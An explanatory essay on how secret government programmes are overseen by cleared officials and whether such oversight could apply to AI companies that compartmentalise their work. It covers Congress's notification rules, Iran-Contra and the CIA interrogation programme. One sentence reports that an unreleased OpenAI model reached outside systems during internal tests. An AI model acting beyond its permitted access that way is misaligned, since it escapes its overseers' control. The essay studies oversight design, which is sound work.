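# Cleared oversight of secret government programmes as a precedent for AI companies

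## How secret programmes are closed off, and why AI companies are compared with them

Cleared oversight is the inspection of a secret programme by people who are allowed to see its secrets but have no part in running it. Governments rely on it for espionage, surveillance and nuclear weapons, where ordinary checks such as newspapers, public accounts and lawsuits work badly because outsiders know too little to use them. In the United States, the overseers include congressional committees and officials inside the agencies; in the United Kingdom, they include a parliamentary committee and a body of judges and inspectors. AI companies are compared with these programmes because they now hide much of their most important work, sometimes from their own staff, using methods borrowed from intelligence agencies.

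### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

An auditor in the US Defense Department might hold a Top Secret clearance, the highest of three levels. A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) lists the official levels by the harm a leak would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

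The auditor finds an odd line in a budget and asks for the files behind it. The programme's security officer refuses. The auditor's clearance makes her eligible to see Top Secret files, but the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* explains that a clearance does not entitle its holder to any particular file. She must also show a need-to-know, meaning that her duties require this particular secret. Officials in the executive branch decide whether they do, however sure she is of her reasons.

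Even people with security clearances can be barred from reading a classified document. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explained why he was not commenting on a leaked document from the National Security Agency. He might well have had the right level of clearance, but his computer was not authorised to hold classified material, so opening the file would have counted as a security breach that he had to report. He could not have read it even in a secure room, because wanting to comment intelligently on a leak does not count as a need-to-know.

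Even if the auditor's superiors agree that her audit requires the files, she may still be refused them, because the programme may be in a compartment. A compartment is a set of secrets open only to people the agency has admitted individually, whatever their clearance. Officials call this being "read in". POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* rightly treats clearance levels and compartments as parallel systems. A compartment is not a fourth level above Top Secret, and a person can hold a Top Secret clearance for a whole career without being admitted to one.

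Intelligence agencies call these arrangements Controlled Access Programs, and other departments run similar Special Access Programs. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022), describes a nested structure, with broad control systems at the top, such as one for human sources, and compartments and sub-compartments beneath them. A database holds the name of everyone with access. To create such a programme, officials must normally find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its classification level are too weak. Without compartments, one spy with a Top Secret clearance could read secrets from across the whole government. But Congress has worried that compartments keep material from people who need it for their work.

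Some of these programmes are also "unacknowledged", so only the people admitted know that they exist. This hinders the auditor more than a refusal would, because she cannot ask for the files of a programme she has never heard of, and a colleague who knows about it may be unable to tell her that it exists. An agency may limit access even for the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, to that office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes.

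An overseer can get past these barriers with an access guarantee, a legal rule entitling the overseer to information, premises or staff. *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* (2017), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, describes a strong example. Under a Pentagon directive of April 2017, the department's senior intelligence oversight official is to have "complete and unrestricted access" to information on its intelligence work, including compartmented information. If the imagined auditor had held that post, the security officer would have had no grounds to refuse her. FAS added that it was unclear from a distance how well the system was working. The same caution applies to most such guarantees, because the people who could report on them are also bound to secrecy.

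### The overseers

Each house of Congress has a select committee on intelligence, and the executive branch usually reports intelligence activities to these two committees. In some cases, notably certain covert operations, it may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both houses and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two committees. Members of Congress rely heavily on staff, but according to the Congressional Research Service, a member of the House may have no more than two cleared personal aides, and those aides may not have access to compartmented intelligence.

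Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and investigate, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is an independent agency that advises the Energy Secretary on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Energy Department, designs, runs and regulates the reactors in US warships. It fits the definition of cleared oversight badly because it regulates the reactors it runs, which also makes it a useful test of whether separating the two roles matters.

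In the United Kingdom, parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examine the work of the intelligence agencies. Judges and inspectors at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approve and audit the use of surveillance powers, so part of their work comes before the agencies act.

### Why AI companies restrict access to their own work

An AI company's model weights and research methods are especially worth stealing. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model without paying to train it. Research methods are the techniques that let a company get a better model from the same computing power, and an employee can pass them on from memory.

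In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for locking up both model weights and research methods. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting or separation between projects, though perhaps only a few dozen at any company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, because researchers were already working out the techniques behind much more powerful future systems. He wanted companies to adopt the government's security clearances, sealed rooms for secret work, constant monitoring and rigid separation of projects. He accepted that these measures would slow the companies down, but thought the national interest justified the delay.

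OpenAI moved partly in this direction. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported "strict access controls" to protect its training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". That July the *Financial Times* described a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could enter only the projects for which they had specific clearance, and only colleagues with access could discuss the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, during its development. City AM, in *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, reported that staff had to be "read in", a phrase used by intelligence agencies, and that even senior people were walled off from one another.

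SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. OpenAI told reporters that it was not reacting to any specific incident. Tents would do little to prevent that kind of copying, which uses a model's answers and needs no insider.

The insider threat became more concrete in October 2026, when US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors also alleged that he had used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty. AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) that employees had complained for years about how widely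 information circulated. Five people said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's tangled structure once gave some protection, but AI agents can now search through the code.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. The company has since restricted access to sensitive work and, according to one person, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Taken together with the reports of tenting from 2025, OpenAI seems to control a few projects tightly and many others loosely, and to have strong reasons to tighten the rest.

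Those reasons are good, which makes the side effect awkward. Like the auditor, a safety researcher without access cannot examine the project herself. She has to ask the people building it to examine it for her, and she can only ask if she knows it exists. Access is not yet that restricted everywhere. Redwood Research noted in *How useful is the information you get* that some compartmentalisation at AI companies keeps employees from learning everything, but estimated that being a technical employee still closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. City AM wrote of frustrated teams and slower collaboration at OpenAI, which is much less serious than a safety team being denied access to a dangerous project.

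Directors are further from the work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, management accepted or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. The directors therefore relied on what the people below them reported. If nobody in the advisory group had been read in to a project, the committee could review the paperwork carefully and still miss the project. This is an inference from the framework's design, not a recorded event, and the design is changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests.

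Confidentiality also limits what safety staff can share outside the company. OpenAI parted ways with three employees who, it told CBS News, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, identified them as safety researchers. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported the allegation that they had shared information with an outside AI safety group. How one judges the case depends largely on whether that information concerned a danger, a trade secret or both.

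*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argued that developing a powerful model and using it inside the company can already put the public at risk, so testing has to start before release. If so, secrecy at AI companies matters more, because outsiders can test the models only after release. METR evaluates AI models independently, and in 2026 it investigated an incident at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who believed the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. People who can use only the public models cannot check whether those employees are right.

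### The argument from precedent

Secret agencies have faced this conflict for decades, and their solution, cleared oversight, might also work for AI companies. The argument for adopting it has three premises.

1. A secret programme can show its secrets to cleared overseers without losing them.
2. Overseers who have this access learn enough to catch serious trouble.
3. AI companies are similar enough to secret agencies for the arrangement to carry over.

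If all three hold, an AI company could open its closed projects to a few cleared people, which would give the public real protection with little loss of security.

The first premise is a reply to companies that cite espionage as their reason for admitting nobody. Leaks by overseers would count against it. A clean record on leaks does not support the second premise, since overseers may have leaked nothing because nobody told them anything important. The second premise depends on whether overseers learned about serious problems from the programme itself, early enough to act, or only from the press.

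An arrangement that does well on one of the first two premises may also do worse on the other as a result. The Gang of Eight keeps secrets very safe because it is so small, but eight busy politicians are poorly placed to investigate anything. The third premise depends on comparing companies with agencies, which differ in some respects. A company has rivals and shareholders, for instance, whereas an agency has a legislature that funds it.

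### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Arrangements for cleared oversight vary so much that no single answer on the second premise fits them all. Five questions cover most of the differences that matter.

1. Must the overseer be told, or must it ask? A duty to inform obliges the overseen body to report without waiting for a request, while access on demand gives the overseer what it asks for, which is little help with a programme it has never heard of.

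2. Who decides what is relevant? If the overseen body judges what the overseer needs to see, need-to-know can turn from a security rule into a means of refusal.

3. Who grants clearance? A body that clears its own overseers can keep out the ones it does not want, or simply take a long time over their paperwork.

4. What follows a refusal? The overseer may be able to go to a court, cut a budget or publish a complaint, or may have nothing to fall back on but another letter.

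5. Whom may the overseer tell? Someone who discovers a serious danger and may report it only to the people who created it has knowledge but not much power.

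## The duty to inform Congress, and the Gang of Eight

On paper, the President must tell Congress about American intelligence programmes without being asked. Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The President must also promptly report illegal activities and any steps to correct them.

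*Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006) traces the wording of the duty to inform Congress to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which a joint committee of Congress oversaw the nuclear programme. When senators reused the wording in 1980, they said they expected agencies to give complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees might require, and to volunteer information instead of waiting for requests.

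The committees receive information, but an operation can go ahead without their approval. The Act gives officials no authority to withhold information from the committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure.

Congress has also tried to deal with programmes that overseers have never heard of. Since 2022, the head of an intelligence agency has had to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees, and the leaders of both houses, before creating a Controlled Access Program or any compartment inside one. The agency head must also send them a list of all active compartments each year. For programmes and compartments created since December 2024, the agency cannot spend intelligence funds on them until it has given the initial notice. A committee with the list can at least ask about a compartment by name, which the auditor imagined earlier could not do.

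### Collection and covert action

The detailed rules depend on whether an activity is a covert action, meaning an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing its role. For example, the CIA would be carrying out a covert action if it secretly paid a newspaper to attack a foreign minister, but collecting intelligence if it tapped his phone.

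Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, covers collection and other ordinary intelligence work. Agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, must keep the committees informed. They must also provide any material the committees request for their work, including the legal basis for an activity. But both duties apply only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters".

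It is unclear how much that qualification allows agencies to withhold. The Senate committee explained in 1980 that agencies might hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of an operation or collection programme in "extremely rare circumstances". Cumming pointed out that this wording covers details, and that Congress never explicitly recognised a right to hide a programme's existence.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), an internal directive also lets each agency decide which activities are significant enough to report. The agency generally has 14 days to give notice after its final decision that it should report an activity, so no deadline applies if it never makes that decision.

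Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets stricter rules for covert action. Suppose the President wants the CIA to pay that newspaper.

1. The President determines that the payments support identifiable foreign policy objectives and are important to national security, and sets this out in a written "finding". In an emergency, officials can simply record the decision at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours.

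2. The finding names every agency with a significant part in the action and specifies whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help to fund it or carry it out. It cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute and, emergencies aside, it cannot cover anything that has already happened.

3. The President reports the finding to both committees in writing, as soon as possible after approving it and before the first payment. Each committee's chair receives a signed copy.

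4. If the plan changes significantly, for example because it now puts lives at risk, the President notifies the committees in writing again.

No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding. The President's signature on the finding makes it hard to claim later that the CIA acted on its own.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

The President can narrow this process in three ways. The best known is to tell only the Gang of Eight, a practice that began as an improvement on telling nobody.

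In 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without informing the intelligence committees, which heard about it only after it had failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, many members sympathised with Carter. One senior Republican said, "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was reportedly furious, and suggested that Presidents could in future tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

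Congress took up the idea later that year. Under a 1974 law, the executive branch had been reporting CIA operations to as many as eight committees. Congress reduced these to the two intelligence committees and let the President limit reporting to the Gang of Eight when this was essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". Neither the 1980 law nor the current text defines those circumstances, and Cumming concluded that the President appears to have sole discretion over them.

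Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The new law defined covert action for the first time and restricted Gang of Eight notices to it. It also made the President responsible for keeping the committees informed, which had previously been the intelligence chiefs' duty. The members who negotiated the final text wrote that Gang of Eight notices were for actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the executive branch to tell equally few of its own people, but the statute includes neither expectation.

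The sponsors of the 1980 law intended the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. But in 2013 the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* found no general procedures of that kind in the committees' rules.

A second way to narrow the audience is to brief only the Gang of Four, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. These briefings are generally oral and mostly concern collection programmes. Neither statute nor the committees' rules provide for them, but the practice is older than the committees, and the committees' leaders have generally accepted it.

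Intelligence chiefs have defended the practice by citing the "due regard" clause. James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, wrote that he had some latitude in how, though not whether, to bring extremely sensitive matters to the committees. Leon Panetta, nominated to lead the CIA, said that he would try to agree with the leaders on when to brief the other members. Some critics call the practice unlawful. They have a fair case when a briefing hides a whole programme's existence from the other members, because the clause provides for protecting secrets but does not mention choosing four people to hear them.

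The informality also has a practical drawback. David Petraeus said at his 2011 confirmation as CIA director that any limited notification had to be reconsidered within 180 days, but the statute's current text attaches that deadline only to covert action. A President who limits a covert action notice therefore has to justify the decision repeatedly, while an agency that briefs four people on a collection programme does not.

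The third option is to delay notice. A President who tells neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight before a covert action begins must "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. In 1991 the negotiators took "timely" to mean within a few days, but Congress put no number of days in the law. President George H.W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to lead the CIA, said he would consider resigning if the delay lasted more than a few days.

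The Congressional Research Service says this duty to inform the full committees applies after every Gang of Eight notice, but the statute's wording covers only cases where neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight was told beforehand. Oddly, this means a President who tells nobody in advance must later tell both committees everything, while one who briefs the Gang of Eight in time can keep the details from everyone else for as long as the reasons for limiting the briefing hold.

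### The veto threat and the 2010 compromise

In 2009 a bill from the House intelligence committee would have let the intelligence committees, rather than the President, decide when to restrict attendance at a briefing. The White House objected in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009), which described the existing arrangement as a "fundamental compact" backed by "a long tradition spanning decades". It warned that President Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto.

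Secrecy News (2009), a newsletter on government secrecy, replied that the tradition dated only from 1980. That is true of the Gang of Eight, although informal briefings for a few leaders are much older. House leaders pulled the bill from the floor in July 2009. FAS's *Admin Threatens Veto Over GAO Role in Intel Oversight* reported a second veto threat in March 2010, again partly over notifying more members of Congress.

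The compromise that Obama signed in October 2010 left the President in charge of the audience but added conditions, all of which are still in the U.S. Code:

- The President must give the reasons for restricting access in writing. The earlier law required a statement of reasons without specifying its form.
- Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all members of the committees or give reasons for continuing to restrict it.
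- The President must tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists, and give them a "general description" of it.
- The President must keep a record of which members of Congress received the notice and when.

The 180-day review is weaker than it looks. Under the current law, the President's renewed reasons for restricting access go only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service described them as going to all committee members. The law also sets no limit on renewals, so a President can keep a covert action restricted for years by writing a new statement every six months.

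The general description could do more, because members who know that something exists can press for details, though its value depends on what the President puts in it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said limited notice was meant to protect sensitive aspects of an activity rather than shield entire programmes, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act* (2010). But the description has to be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" the other members. Her Republican counterpart, Kit Bond, conceded in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010) that this made the provision "somewhat weaker" than the original.

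To preserve the administration's flexibility, Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, wrote to Feinstein and Bond that the President could write whatever description he thought appropriate, and asked them to confirm that they agreed. Obama (2010) repeated the point in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010*, and added that the new duty to give the committees the "legal basis" for an activity did not require him to disclose privileged legal advice. On that reading, a President could probably comply with one bland sentence.

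### Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003, administration officials briefed the Gang of Four on a National Security Agency programme that intercepted communications without court orders. One of the four was Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Based on public descriptions, Cumming classed the programme as intelligence collection and concluded that telling only congressional leaders therefore appeared inconsistent with the law.

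Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. According to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he wrote by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the programme. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) cites a journalist's account that officials had told Rockefeller he had to write the letter himself.

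Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The duty to inform had worked in that he knew about the programme, but he still could not judge it.

Cheney did not reply. Before writing, Rockefeller had consulted his party's staff director on the committee without revealing what the briefing was about. He released the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had exposed the programme. He first checked with General Michael Hayden, who ran the agency at the time of the briefing, that the letter contained nothing classified.

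Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefings. He replied that a senator with concerns had tools available, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", as The Washington Times (2005) reported. He also recalled Rockefeller telling Cheney many times that he supported the programme. The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003, but it does not show what he said in other meetings.

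The tools Roberts had in mind included requesting committee or legislative action, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. Either would have needed votes from senators who did not know that the programme existed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Gang of Eight could also try to cut funding by urging the committees not to refill the reserve fund that initially pays for covert actions, but they would first have to tell the committees about the action.

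Rockefeller may have been legally free to tell his colleagues. Cumming found no law that stopped committee leaders from sharing such information with other members, and the Senate committee's rules gave every member access to all papers it received. But an oral briefing leaves no papers, and some members who attended said that the executive branch had forbidden them to share anything. To test whether he was free to share what he knew, Rockefeller would have had to defy the White House over a secret counterterrorism programme less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

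Private objections sometimes work. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he said. But Hoekstra belonged to the President's party, and his complaint succeeded because Bush was willing to listen, whereas Rockefeller had no way to make Cheney answer.

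### Whether narrow notice is justified

The case for narrow notice rests on operations like the Iran rescue, where a leak could have killed the people involved. Panetta argued that where disclosure would put lives at risk, it might be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders. Bayh's argument is stronger. A President who has to choose between telling everyone and telling no one may well tell no one, and telling eight members is better than that.

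Critics reply that the eight cannot oversee these programmes properly. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Bush in 2006 that members at these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Third Way's *Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing* argued that briefing only the leaders had left the committees unable to act as a body. Supporters answer that members can still appeal to the President or use Congress's control of the budget. Rockefeller's experience suggests that the White House can ignore an objection, and that members will struggle to get a programme's budget cut if they cannot explain why.

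The security benefit also varies more than supporters tend to admit. In 2002 the two committees had a combined 35 members. Not telling most of them about a rescue planned by a few dozen officials might substantially reduce the risk of a leak, but it would reduce the risk much less if hundreds of officials and contractors already knew about a programme. The 1991 negotiators were therefore right to expect equal restraint from the executive branch, and it matters that the statute does not require it.

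Narrow notice is easy to defend in an emergency, but much harder as the permanent arrangement for a programme that has become routine. A rescue is over within days, and the committees can then hear everything, whereas a surveillance programme may run for years with the same few members responsible for checking it throughout.

Letting expert staff into the briefings could repair some of the damage without briefing any more politicians. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said that under Bush he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings, which left his side "at a huge disadvantage". Officials have sometimes let the committees' staff directors attend Gang of Four briefings. Admitting one lawyer and one technical expert for each committee would add four people, and would have given Rockefeller the help he told Cheney he lacked.

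## How often the duty to inform Congress has been evaded

Nobody outside the government can work out how often officials evade the duty to inform Congress. The known cases are a minimum, because some evasions may never be discovered. Most proper notices are also secret, so there is no total to compare the evasions with. A decade without a scandal may mean either that officials obeyed the law or that they hid their evasions better.

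In 2013, the Congressional Research Service looked at Gang of Eight notices but left open whether Presidents had limited them to highly sensitive covert actions, whether Presidents had given reasons, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to tell the full committees.

Officials can evade the duty by giving no notice, late notice, misleading notice, or notice to too few people. A single operation can involve several of these. Misleading notice is probably the hardest to detect, because the overseers think they have already been told.

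### The Contra operation

From 1981 the CIA used money from Congress to arm the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) describes how this support ended after it emerged in spring 1984 that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours without adequately notifying Congress. That October Congress cut off all money for the Contras' military operations.

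President Ronald Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul". The staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, took over the work. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, ran a private network with its own aircraft, ship and Swiss bank accounts. Reagan, his national security adviser and the council's staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries to pay for the war. Reagan signed no finding for the operation, and nobody notified Congress.

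The House intelligence committee nearly uncovered Oliver North's secret support for the Contras in 1985. That August, the *New York Times* reported that North was raising money for them and giving them military advice. Lee Hamilton, the committee's chairman, asked Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about the report at a private meeting in September. Joel Brinkley recounts the meeting in his introduction to an abridged edition of the *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988). Hamilton asked the same question in several ways, and McFarlane denied everything. "I for one am willing to take you at your word," Hamilton said, and the committee dropped its inquiry.

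McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, repeated the assurances in 1986, and North himself denied his role to the committee. North later conceded that he had helped make statements to Congress that were "false" and "evasive and wrong". The operation became public in October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and the surviving crew member said he worked for the CIA.

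Hamilton had put the right question to McFarlane a year before investigators could force out the answer. In 1987 Hamilton chaired the House committee investigating the affair, which worked with a Senate committee. Together they had nearly 100 staff, the power to demand documents, and extracts from Reagan's diary, and they still took almost 11 months to answer the question. Overseers who can read the files have some way to check what officials tell them, instead of having to rely on the officials' honesty.

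The failure to notify Congress of the Contra operation is the clearest breach of the law among the known cases. In the Congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the majority pointed out that only the President could decide to delay or limit notice. Reagan had made no such decision about the operation and said he had not known of it. The majority found a second breach in the White House's failure to report an attempt to free American hostages using Drug Enforcement Administration agents.

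Eight Republicans on the committees dissented and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Says Reagan Failed Duty*, attributed the administration's errors to "mistakes in judgment and nothing more". That description is hard to apply to denials that North himself called false, though it may fit some decisions.

### The arms sales to Iran

The same White House staff ran the arms sales to Iran. In the summer of 1985 Reagan let Israel send American-made missiles to Iran, hoping that Iran would get hostages in Lebanon released. He signed no finding at the time. In December he signed one that was supposed to cover a shipment made the previous month. Poindexter destroyed that finding a year later because, he testified, it would have been politically embarrassing.

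On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that authorised the United States to supply arms directly. Associated Press' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) reproduces it. Reagan ordered the CIA director not to report the finding to Congress "until I otherwise direct", citing "extreme sensitivity and security risks". A CIA lawyer's first draft had contained the usual instruction to report it.

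Reagan never gave that further direction while the sales remained secret. A Beirut weekly revealed them in November 1986, ten months after the finding. CIA director William Casey then told angry members of the intelligence committees that he had been under orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Angry After Iran Briefing*.

The administration said it kept silent because a leak could endanger the hostages. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees found no evidence for this. The hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive, and the intelligence committees often received secrets that could cost American lives if leaked. The White House had also shared the information with Iranian and Israeli officials, private businessmen without clearances, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. The committees' majority concluded that the administration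 had kept quiet because it expected Congress to object.

Whether the delay was illegal depends on how long a President can wait and still inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Walter Huddleston, who sponsored the 1980 law in the Senate, had said that a President could withhold prior notice only when there was no time to give it. Six weeks after the sales came to light, the Justice Department's lawyers disagreed. *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) argued that the President controls foreign relations under the Constitution and could therefore wait until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. In a footnote, the lawyers conceded that there was "room for some dispute" about a delay of several months, and that they had written the opinion under urgent time pressure.

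Officials later tried to narrow this argument. *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989) describes a draft letter in which the Justice Department interpreted its opinion as covering extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, and only while they lasted.

Reagan's delay stretched the law so far that it had little force left. On the 1986 reading, the President might never have to report an operation that keeps failing, because its success would always lie ahead. The Iran sales kept failing in this way. Iran received shipment after shipment, but only three hostages came home. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees did not call the delay a violation, but said that it "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute". They also thought that the administration might have abandoned the plan rather than disclose it. If so, much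 of the benefit of the duty to inform may come from discouraging operations that officials would be ashamed to report, and nobody can count those either.

Kurtz (1986) reported in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* that a President faced no penalty for failing to give timely notice. Officials who lied about the Iran-Contra affair did face prosecution. Walsh, the independent counsel, recorded in the *Executive Summary* of his final report that McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeal courts overturned both verdicts because of testimony they had given Congress under immunity. President George H.W. Bush pardoned several other officials in 1992.

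Walsh also found that senior officials had deliberately withheld large volumes of notes and other records from investigators. He obtained much of the best evidence of a cover-up only in his last year of active investigation, too late for most prosecutions. The 1987 committees therefore saw only part of what had happened, even though this was the most thoroughly investigated case.

### The CIA interrogation programme

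After Iran-Contra, the executive branch more often evaded the duty by telling a few leaders and keeping the rest of Congress out. Examples include the warrantless surveillance that troubled Rockefeller and the CIA's interrogation programme. There is a better record of what the leaders were told about the interrogation programme.

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorists as a covert action, but his authorisation did not mention interrogation. In August 2002 CIA officers began to waterboard a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, strapping him down and pouring water over a cloth on his face until he felt he was drowning. The agency first described its new methods to the leaders of the intelligence committees that September, after it had used them.

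The leaders later disagreed about what they had heard. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that the briefers had not told her the CIA was already using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the Republican chairman, who attended the same briefing, disputed her account. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, did not remember hearing about waterboarding. The CIA gave him the dates of four briefings it said he had attended. Graham, who recorded his daily activities in notebooks, found that three of them had never happened, and the agency accepted the correction. The record of attendance that Congress required in 2010 should prevent such disputes over dates, but it will not settle disputes over what a briefer said.

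The other members of the Senate committee learned about the programme on 6 September 2006, the day Bush announced it to the public. By then, 117 of the 119 people the CIA is known to have held had entered its custody. The committee's later study found that before that day the agency had refused to answer members' questions about interrogation.

The CIA at least stretched the law, and probably broke it, by briefing only the Gang of Four on a covert action. A significant change to a covert action requires its own notice, and it is hard to see how adding waterboarding to a plan for detaining prisoners could be insignificant. This weakens the agency's best defence, which is that the 2001 authorisation already covered detention, so interrogation needed no new notice.

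### The Senate study and the search of its computers

Much of what the CIA told the full committees in its briefings was wrong. In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate committee had its staff read the written records of those sessions, and in March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole programme. The staff went through more than six million pages of CIA documents.

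The committee published a summary of its study in December 2014. The committee concluded that the CIA had given the committee's leaders inaccurate information before September 2006 and had continued to mislead the full committee afterwards. The errors concerned how interrogators had used the methods and what intelligence they had obtained. In one appendix, the staff compared the April 2007 testimony of Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, with the agency's own records and listed the discrepancies.

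The CIA conceded that it had made mistakes, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. Several Republicans on the committee also rejected the main conclusions, and critics objected that the staff had conducted no interviews of their own. A false statement to Congress is a crime only if the speaker knows it is false, but intent matters less for the duty to inform. A committee that has received wrong information about a programme is not "fully and currently informed", whether the briefer lied or was careless.

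The staff did this work in a CIA building, on computers the agency supplied. The CIA had agreed to keep out of the part of the network where the staff stored their files. The staff found an internal CIA review, begun under Panetta, that Feinstein said agreed with some of the committee's criticisms. In January 2014 the agency searched the staff's side of the network to find out how they had obtained the review. When Feinstein made the search public in March, John Brennan, the CIA director, denied that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers.

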